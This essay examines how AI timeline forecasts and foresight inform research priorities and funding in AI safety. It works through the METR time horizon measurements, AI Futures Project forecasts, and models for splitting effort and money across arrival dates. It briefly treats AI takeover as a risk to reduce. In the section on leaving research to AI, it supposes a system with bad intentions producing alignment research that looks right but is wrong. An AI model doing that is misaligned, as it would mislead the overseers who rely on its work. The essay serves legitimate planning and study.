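# How forecasts and foresight inform research priorities in AI safety

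## Forecasts, foresight and the choice of research

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. It includes very different activities. Some researchers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network, and they have to report quickly because the next model makes their results outdated. Others work on interpretability, which means studying a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. An interpretability project can run for years, and much of its value depends on future systems resembling the ones under study. Long-run theory is even further from any product. A theorist may try to prove under what conditions an agent would let people switch it off, and nobody may be able to apply the proof for a decade.

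These activities compete for people and money, so someone has to choose among them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their own safety teams work on. Foundations and public agencies decide which outside proposals get grants, and some governments run their own institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Individual researchers also choose, and a doctoral student who picks a topic commits several years to it. All of them choose before they know when advanced AI will arrive, what form it will take or which research will succeed. Forecasts are supposed to help them choose, but it is harder to tell whether forecasts change which projects people fund or pursue than whether people read them.

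### Forecast and foresight

A forecast states how likely a defined future event or quantity is, so that someone can check it later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes her January 2026 forecast of the "time horizon" that the best AI model would reach by the end of the year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and now employs Cotra, defines time horizon as the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. The record was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Soon afterwards, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours. The measurement was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too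 conservative.

Public predictions about AI often lack that precision. For example, Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define "powerful AI" before it could estimate the chance of it arriving on time, which it put at around 6%.

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures, often without assigning them probabilities. Its methods include scenarios, horizon scans (systematic searches for early signs of change) and Delphi surveys, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. The best-known scenario in AI safety is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They said they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would help people prepare. In a later interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026),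 Lifland said that adding detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives readers specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is improbable.

A scenario can still contain forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. The year in *AI 2027*'s title was not the group's best guess. Kokotajlo wrote on X, in a post quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that the group already expected things to take longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

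In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the think tank RAND that language models drafted under the direction of human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want policymakers to use forecasts in the manner of foresight. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) the same way. They define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The advice suits a ministry that can maintain several contingency plans at once, but it helps a research funder less. A funder has to split a fixed budget, and any split implies a view of how likely each future is and how much good the funded work would do if that future came about.

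### The forecasts that bear on research

Forecasts of when decisive AI systems will arrive attract much of the attention because they set the deadline for research. A five-year theory programme is of little use if those systems appear in two years. The speed of progress matters separately. If AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months, researchers will have little time to study an intermediate system and correct their mistakes, so the work they did beforehand will matter more. The type of system also matters, since an interpretability method for today's neural networks may be useless on a different design. Estimates of each risk's size affect how much effort goes to, say, criminal misuse rather than loss of human control. Priorities also depend on how likely a line of research is to succeed and on its tractability, meaning how much progress extra money would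 bring.

Forecasts of whether research will succeed are the closest to the funder's decision, but they are awkward to make because success depends on what the funder does. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates ordinary questions (will X happen?) from conditional ones (if Y happens, how likely is X?) and causal ones (would Y cause X?). Suppose forecasters say that an interpretability method is more likely to work if a large foundation backs it. Foundations tend to back methods that already look promising, so this conditional forecast could be right even if the money made no difference. The funder needs the answer to the causal question. Cheap AI forecasters may eventually supply such answers in bulk, but when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, tested AI forecasters about a year before the post, they did significantly worse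 on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### From a forecast to a decision

A foundation considering a five-year fellowship for theorists will change its plan because of a forecast only if several things happen. Somebody has to ask a question whose answer matters to the plan, such as how likely AI is to take over most AI research before the fellows finish, and a forecaster has to answer it. The programme officer has to receive the answer before the grant round closes, and she has to believe it. She also needs another option for the forecast to favour, perhaps one-year grants for testing current models, and then she or her board has to move the money. The process can fail at any of these steps, and greater accuracy helps with only one of them. A programme officer with forty proposals and a week to read them may never get to the forecast, an example of what economists call bounded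 rationality.

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, in part because forecasts often aren't linked to the options they have. They can't tell from a 20% chance of some event, for example, whether a given action would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking conditional questions and setting triggers, which are observable events, chosen in advance, that prompt a change of plan. One such trigger is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Triggers also let an organisation wait to observe something instead of guessing at it now. Waiting is worthwhile when the value of information (the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before) exceeds the expected loss from the delay.

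Anthropic already has such a trigger. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set it at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans to have taken specific steps by then, such as making its models harder to steal. Someone still has to judge whether a trigger has been reached. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

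People can also be slow to recognize progress that has already happened. A separate METR report that same day led many people to revise their expectations within days. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi asked why they had needed the report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace of development for months. A plausible answer is that people discount a company's claims about itself until an outsider has checked them.

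Researchers who study how officials use evidence distinguish between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, drawing heavily on the sociologist Carol Weiss's 1970s work on government and social science. The use is instrumental if the foundation drops the fellowship because of the forecast. It is conceptual if the foundation drops nothing but its staff start to think of research as having a deadline, which may shape grants years later. It is symbolic if the board had already turned against theory and quotes the forecast to justify itself.

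A citation in a grant memo shows that the foundation knew of the forecast, but not that the forecast changed its choice. To establish that influence, one needs evidence of what the foundation would have done otherwise, such as a draft budget written before the forecast came out, a decision rule that the board wrote down in advance, or the choices of a similar funder that never saw the forecast. A missing citation is weak evidence that the forecast had no influence, since people rarely cite what changed their thinking.

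The AI Futures Project's own output illustrates the difficulty. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. For the agreement, the post links to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group had already published by August, when it expected events to come later. A reader of the post alone could take the recommendation to be a result of the new forecast, which may well have made the call more urgent but cannot have been the origin of the plan.

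### How far apart current forecasts are

"Timelines" means a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability, but people who use the word often have different levels in mind. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 69 years later, in 2116. Even under a single definition, differences in framing can move answers by another ten to 15 years. The two medians were also 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, estimates for AGI have gone from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025.

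The AI Futures Project uses narrower milestones. Its "automated coder" is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to a news item (AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer*, 2026). The two are close collaborators and share a model, but their medians were still two years apart.

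Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how such a date comes about. The simplest of their methods starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. Reaching the milestone would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts it in spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time closer to 3.6 months, which would move the date to late 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same formula gives spring 2030.

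Other inputs can matter far more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which had 33 parameters and relied on time horizons, because changing one parameter could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepted in August that this approach had huge weaknesses and added two others, based on uplift and on company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they conceded that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the group's overall views are based only partly on modelling. Halstead, for one, lowered the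 model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

New evidence overtook the August forecasts within three months. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out METR's serious caveats: the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have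 been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues read the report as implying that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model distribution had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Their separate methods still give dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

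| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 (Kokotajlo) | An AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
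| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey of 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour, including adoption | Median 2116 |

The survey answers are three years old, which explains some of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. But people looking at recent evidence also disagree. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the fast forecasts are based on tidy benchmark tasks, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real research. The length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam uses little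 data from Anthropic, which has released less of it, and METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they examined.

Further benchmark results may not bring the two sides together. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, so a record score can change Lifland's views considerably while barely affecting Erdil's.

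Anyone choosing research this year therefore has to do so with the disagreement unresolved. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below one half. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it relies entirely on 2027 and has no fallback if no such researcher arrives that year.

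## Models for dividing effort across possible arrival dates

A funder who takes thezvi's advice will pay for some work that could matter in 2027 and some that needs longer, and then has to decide how much of each. The simplest models of that decision give every scenario a weight:

weight of a scenario = probability of the scenario × leverage of the work aimed at it

A scenario's leverage is how much good a given effort does if that scenario happens. Suppose a funder sees a 20% chance that decisive AI systems arrive within two years and an 80% chance that they arrive later, and thinks a grant would do four times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. Multiplying probability by leverage gives the two scenarios the same weight, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Forecasters can supply the 20%, but the factor of four needs a separate estimate.

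How a funder should divide money across scenarios depends on how returns diminish as well as on the scenarios' weights. If every dollar did as much good as the one before, the funder should put everything into the scenario with the greatest weight. Diminishing returns are a reason to split the money. In one simple case, each doubling of spending on a scenario brings the same gain, and work aimed at one scenario is useless in the others. The good done by the last dollar in a scenario is then proportional to the scenario's weight divided by the money already spent on it. A budget does the most good when the last dollar does equal good in every scenario, which in this case means spending in proportion to the weights.

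### Planning on a median date

In *Timelines to what?*, Levin, who works on AI policy at the foundation Coefficient Giving, imagines someone deciding whether to do a master's degree in public policy that would take up 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective in each later year until 2036, after which it would make no difference. Suppose she plans around a single arrival date for transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation as a whole), the end of 2033. Without the degree, she has seven years of work at normal impact. With it, she has five years at 1.4 times normal impact, which is also equivalent to seven normal years, so the two options tie.

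A probability distribution over arrival dates breaks the tie. The degree takes away two years of work at the start and adds 0.4 of a year for every year she works from 2029 through 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, she loses two years of work. If it arrives at the end of 2032, she has a net loss of 0.4 of a year, and if it arrives after 2036, she has a net gain of 1.2 years. With chances of 20%, 30% and 50% on those three outcomes, her expected gain is 0.08 of a year. Levin's own distribution, which uses four-year periods, also narrowly favors the degree. Posting as tlevin on the EA Forum, where many people in AI safety discuss strategy, he has complained that people plan too much around a median year.

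Levin then replaces the arrival date with the timing of the decisions that shape AI's effects, which he thinks matters more. Some of those decisions come before a given technical milestone and some come years after it. He takes his numbers from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose capability forecasts are fairly early, with roughly a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But in a conversation that Levin reports, Greenblatt put only about 15% of "decision importance" before 2029, with 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. On these figures, the degree has a larger advantage than before.

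Levin's last step is to multiply by leverage, which he sets at 3 for work before 2029, 1 for work in 2029–36 and 1/3 for work after 2036. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing each by their total, 103.3, gives the weights in the fourth column below. The last two columns repeat the calculation with milder multipliers.

| Period | Decision importance (Greenblatt, as Levin reports it) | Levin's multiplier | Weight | Milder multiplier | Weight |
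|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1.5 | 24% |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 27% |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 2/3 | 28% |

Under Levin's multipliers, the period before 2029 has nearly twice the weight of any other, but under the milder ones it has only the third-largest weight. Levin got his multipliers by crudely repurposing the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and he says the numbers could well be totally wrong.

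Levin's conclusion about the degree holds even if his weights are somewhat wrong. Starting work at once lets the student act on all the importance up to 2036, which is 87 points under his weights. Taking the degree gives her 1.4 times the 43 points that fall after 2028, or about 60. Under the milder weights she still does better without it, by 72 to 67. The two options tie when work before 2029 has 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, so skipping the degree is better if the true figure is any higher. A funder dividing a budget can't rely on a similar threshold, because the split changes with every change in the multipliers.

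Levin adds that research aimed at long timelines fares worse than the degree because researchers must guess now what AI development will look like in 2031, when a graduate could adapt to it. He also thinks the AI safety field as a whole is probably not far from the split his weights imply.

### Do early scenarios deserve extra weight?

Levin takes his two reasons for favouring early scenarios from Greenblatt. The first is neglectedness. If AI takes longer to arrive, world leaders and many others will probably start working on the problem, so one person's contribution will make up a smaller share of the total. The second is tractability. If AI arrives soon, people already know which companies and countries will probably build it, roughly which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office, so they can aim their work more precisely.

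Both reasons are about how much a person can reduce the risk of disaster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also considers how much that reduction would be worth. It distinguishes between reducing the chance that AI systems take control from humans and improving the future if they don't, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

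takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without takeover × probability of avoiding takeover

The note compares three dates for full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). The note's two estimators, Mia and Will, each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the probabilities they gave to four things going right. Each row in the table assumes success in the rows above it.

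| What has to go right (Mia / Will) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly all resources | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and bargain well with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
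| Value of the future, where 1 is close to the best possible | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Medium timelines look best because short and long timelines each have a particular danger. If AI automates its own development by 2027, progress will probably be very fast, and one company or government could gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone else can respond. By 2045, China is much more likely to lead in AI, and both estimators think extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does. Mia, for example, puts the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage at 10% on short timelines, 30% on medium and 50% on long.

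Mia's and Will's values differ by a factor of between three and five, depending on the date, mostly because Will is much more pessimistic about people's values. That disagreement cancels out, because the comparison between dates uses only ratios. The future is worth 29% more on medium timelines than on short ones by Mia's numbers and 54% more by Will's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. (Mia's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14, but that doesn't affect this comparison.)

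Given this ratio, someone trying to prevent takeover should favour short timelines if she can reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in them than in longer ones. For example, if she could lower the risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario, she would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in a 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today meet this threshold.

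Forethought suggests that funders instead concentrate on dates closer to 2035, because money is harder to use quickly. If AI research were automated by 2027, the field would lack skilled people more than money, and could not train enough of them in time to use tens of billions of dollars. By 2035, invested money would have grown and new organisations would have had time to form. Progress might also be slow enough for funders to spend heavily on human-level AI researchers that people can still control. For people trying to improve futures in which no takeover occurs, Forethought tentatively suggests dates around 2045, since humanity is more likely to have kept control in those later scenarios and it is unclear whether their work would achieve more or less.

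Mia and Will concede that their estimates are fragile. They had expected long timelines to come out best but changed their minds during the exercise, mainly because of China. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. Their method is more durable than the estimates, and it can also correct Levin's calculation. If his multiplier of 3 is about right but measures only risk reduction, dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 still favors early work by a factor of about 2 to 2.3.

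The note also leaves out probability, so readers have to account for how likely each arrival date is. For anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the difference in probability between 2027 and 2035 probably matters more than a 30–50% difference in value.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks nobody should be confident enough to plan mainly around one date. Well-informed people disagree widely about timelines, and many are very uncertain themselves. When Ord made this argument earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of happening by then and a 10% chance of happening after 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away. In July he told Wiblin (2026) that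 AGI could easily be more than a decade off.

Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. They tend to undervalue projects that take five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would have had without that risk.

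Ord acknowledges that direct work may also be worth more now because few people are doing it, and Levin's multiplier can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. If work in the early scenarios has three times the leverage, they account for 0.6 of a total weight of 1.4, and a book that misses them keeps 57% of its value rather than 80%. Writing the book could still be the best choice for someone who would write an unusually good one. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

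Greenblatt replied that he agreed that the distribution is broad but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. Besides the arguments that Levin borrows, Greenblatt claimed that work aimed at early arrival remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If he is right, a funder should put more into early scenarios than their weight alone suggests, because some of the money also supports progress in the later ones. Another commenter disputed Ord's picture of the field, arguing that many researchers study problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as though there were plenty of time, and that hardly anyone asks how those problems would get solved if AI came soon.

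Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists considerations for prioritizing fast scenarios and for prioritizing slow ones. One is how dangerous a person thinks AI is overall, which could lead two people with identical timelines to make opposite choices. Someone who expects things to go well by default will find most of the danger in unusually fast scenarios and should work on those. Someone who expects disaster by default will find most of the hope in slow scenarios, where people have time to prepare, and might do more good working on those.

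Delaney also points out that switching from short to long timelines is easier than switching back, because a person who turns out to have more time can use it to make a new plan. One commenter similarly recommended doing short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if there is still time. But community building and some international agreements require many years of sequential work, so lost time can't be made up at the end. Delaney suggests that people specialise according to their position, with staff at leading AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

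### When to work and when to spend

A related group of models deals with when to make the effort, rather than how to divide it between scenarios. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, identified one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, so early research may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would have done anyway. But some work is more valuable the earlier it happens. Ord's examples were changing the direction of a field, gaining skills and recruiting people who later recruit others. Research that must be done in a fixed sequence also needs an early start, though he was least sure how much this mattered.

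Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that recruitment or better planning had ten times the value. He recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more direct research. That advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. If such systems arrive in 2027 or 2028, a field that followed his schedule would have had three or four years for the second stage rather than about 16. Ord allowed for some early research, partly because it attracts recruits. A commenter went further and argued that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research.

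A year later, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put numbers on the same trade-off. He compared AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. Since nobody knew even roughly how hard the safety problem was, he assumed that each doubling of total work would add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra unit of work is then worth less the more work the problem will eventually receive:

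value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon)

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this measure, work on the less likely early scenario was about three times as valuable, almost entirely because so few people would have time to work on the problem.

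The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that all work on a problem attracts more work at a steady exponential rate. The ratio of past work on the two problems then replaces the last two ratios. The median for this ratio was 3, giving 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later work was about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

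Individual estimates varied widely, from 1.4 to 30 for the future-work ratio alone. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every input and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and recommended more effort on estimating the inputs. He did think the results ruled out either scenario being several orders of magnitude more important than the other, which would mean that a very good project in either could beat a typical project in the other.

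Money differs from labour because a funder can invest it and have more later. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a post on the EA Forum, models all donors to AI safety as sharing a single pot of money. Once a decade, the donors choose how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They don't know in advance when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have funded enough research; otherwise, the donors can spend the remaining money on other good things.

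In this model, shorter timelines mean faster spending. With a median AGI date of 2050, the best schedule peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a century away, donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. With a median only a decade away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% afterwards if AGI still hasn't come. The post includes this check because people have poor intuitions about compound growth.

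A variant of the post's model addresses a commenter's question about what would happen if the scarce resource were people rather than money, though its author wasn't sure it represented the problem correctly. It assumes that the field has 1% of the workforce it needs and that recruitment returns 20% a year. With the median arrival date still at 2050, the best schedule is for everyone to recruit until 2050 and only then start research, because the field is so short of people that early research would hardly help. This schedule produces no new research if AGI arrives before 2050, which has a 50% chance in the model.

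Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a far more detailed model with about 40 inputs. A stripped-down version needs only three lines:

yearly change in money = investment return − spending

yearly change in research = spending^0.3

goal = the sum, over all years, of P(AGI arrives that year) × P(it goes well, given the research done by then)

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra research helps most when the field is partly prepared, and does little when it is badly unprepared or almost certain to succeed. In the full model, money can also buy influence over AI developers, which has a half-life of about three years and gets more expensive as competitors arrive.

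The table shows the average share of capital that Cook and Corlouer found it best to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Elsewhere in the text, the hard cases with later dates range from about 6% to 9%. The importance of timing also varies. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the outcome by 39% when the problem was of medium difficulty and the median date was 2030, but by under 2% when the problem was hard and the median date was 2050.

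Under the S-shaped curve, a funder with little money may do best to save until it can afford the steep part, while one with ten times as much should spend quickly to get there. In a few cases, the best plan is to bet on long timelines even though AGI will probably come soon, because nothing the funder can afford would help much in the near term. If funders learned for certain that AGI was six months away and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the outcome in the model improved by 36%. The prospect of such a warning also justified faster spending beforehand, which Cook and Corlouer had not expected.

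Many of the inputs were Cook's own quick guesses, which took him as little as five minutes each. He counted $32.3 billion of community wealth, $17 billion of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after publication. In the original model, money grew smoothly, at about 20% a year at first, so the model could not represent such a collapse.

At the end of November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges and let investments lose money. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results still supported spending more than the community did, but the simulation used few samples and the rates were well below most of the earlier ones.

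Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how it treats outside research. Universities or governments might solve part of the problem, especially if AGI is decades away, but the model has no proper way to include this work. In the model, the funder's spending also cannot delay AGI.

Cook and Corlouer also built an alternative model in which the community uses up people, skills and trust instead of money. Effort in this model peaks after the most likely year for AGI, because waiting lets the community grow. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered if it was an argument against the model. The peak comes late partly because the curve Cook and Corlouer fitted to AGI dates gives almost no probability to the next few years. They accept that a different curve would raise early spending.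 Anyone who now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would need a different curve.

With a median AGI date about eight to ten years away, the EA Forum post arrives at spending 5% a year, and Cook and Corlouer at 25–35%. Much of the gap probably comes from how the models treat money left over after AGI. In the post, donors want some left over, whereas Cook and Corlouer give it no value. An earlier draft of the post also gave it no value and produced much faster spending. This difference would remain even if forecasters agreed exactly on the date of AGI.

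### Leaving unfinished research to AI

All these models penalise research that would finish too late. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this penalty. It argues that AI systems able to do research will need direction, and that a half-developed theory gives people something specific to ask them to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress could therefore be valuable even if humans alone would need decades to finish the work. The argument concerns agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and choose, rather than interpretability of language models, which could have uses much sooner.

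In the basic model, this gives long-run research some leverage in early scenarios instead of none. Under Levin's weights, a programme that becomes useful only after 2028 keeps 56% of its value. If AI could recover half of the programme's value in the early scenarios, the total would rise to 78%. A critic in the comments thought short timelines cut the value of such work by a factor of ten, in which case the total would be only about 60%. The argument could therefore be enough to justify a theory programme or make almost no difference, depending on how much a head start is worth.

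The head start isn't worth much unless somebody assigns AI systems to the agenda. One commenter expected this to depend on the leaders of AI companies, who may ignore research they don't respect. Another answered that outside researchers could do it themselves as long as companies kept selling access to nearly their best models. Others doubted that companies would, since a model good enough to do original research might be too dangerous or too profitable to share. Even if companies did, they might keep most of their computing power for their own projects. Theorists who accept the argument therefore have reason to make their agendas credible to those companies, or at least easy for someone new to pick up.

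The AI also has to be trustworthy. A system with bad intentions could produce alignment research that looks right but is wrong, so a method for checking the results may be more useful to hand over than an unfinished theory. The theory could also be wrong from the start and misdirect the AI. The critic who suggested the factor of ten also pointed out that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will keep its value.

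Another difficulty with the argument is that AI systems that can finish decades of theory in months could probably also repeat the first few years of it in weeks, so the human head start would save very little. A head start is worth more when it provides something that faster thinking can't quickly replace. A commenter gave the example of ageing research, where AI can't speed up the years it takes to follow people as they grow old. For theory, the closest equivalent may be a clear account of what would count as a solution, because people will need one to judge what the AI produces. How much safety research AI can take over is a separate forecasting question.

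### Working with a guessed multiplier

Nobody has measured how leverage varies with AI's arrival date. That would require comparing what the same grant achieved in a history where AI came early and in one where it came late. The available figures are the judgements of a few knowledgeable people, who are often colleagues and mostly have a stake in the answer.

It can be hard to tell from the final weights how much of the result is guesswork. Levin gives the period before 2029 a weight of 44%, using an importance of 15% and a multiplier of 3. If the importance were 30%, with the other periods reduced in proportion, the milder multipliers would give 43%. A funder using the first set of inputs would be relying on a guess about leverage, and a funder using the second on a belief about timing, yet they would make nearly the same grants this year. New evidence about timing would affect them differently,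 and a reader would need to see their inputs to understand why.

Guesses matter less when the model produces a break-even point. The prospective student needs to know whether early work has more than 1.2 times the leverage of later work, and the researcher deciding whether to focus on 2027 needs to know whether she could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that scenario. People can often answer such questions without a precise figure. The choice is clear if every multiplier they find plausible falls on the same side of the break-even point, and otherwise they at least know what they disagree about.

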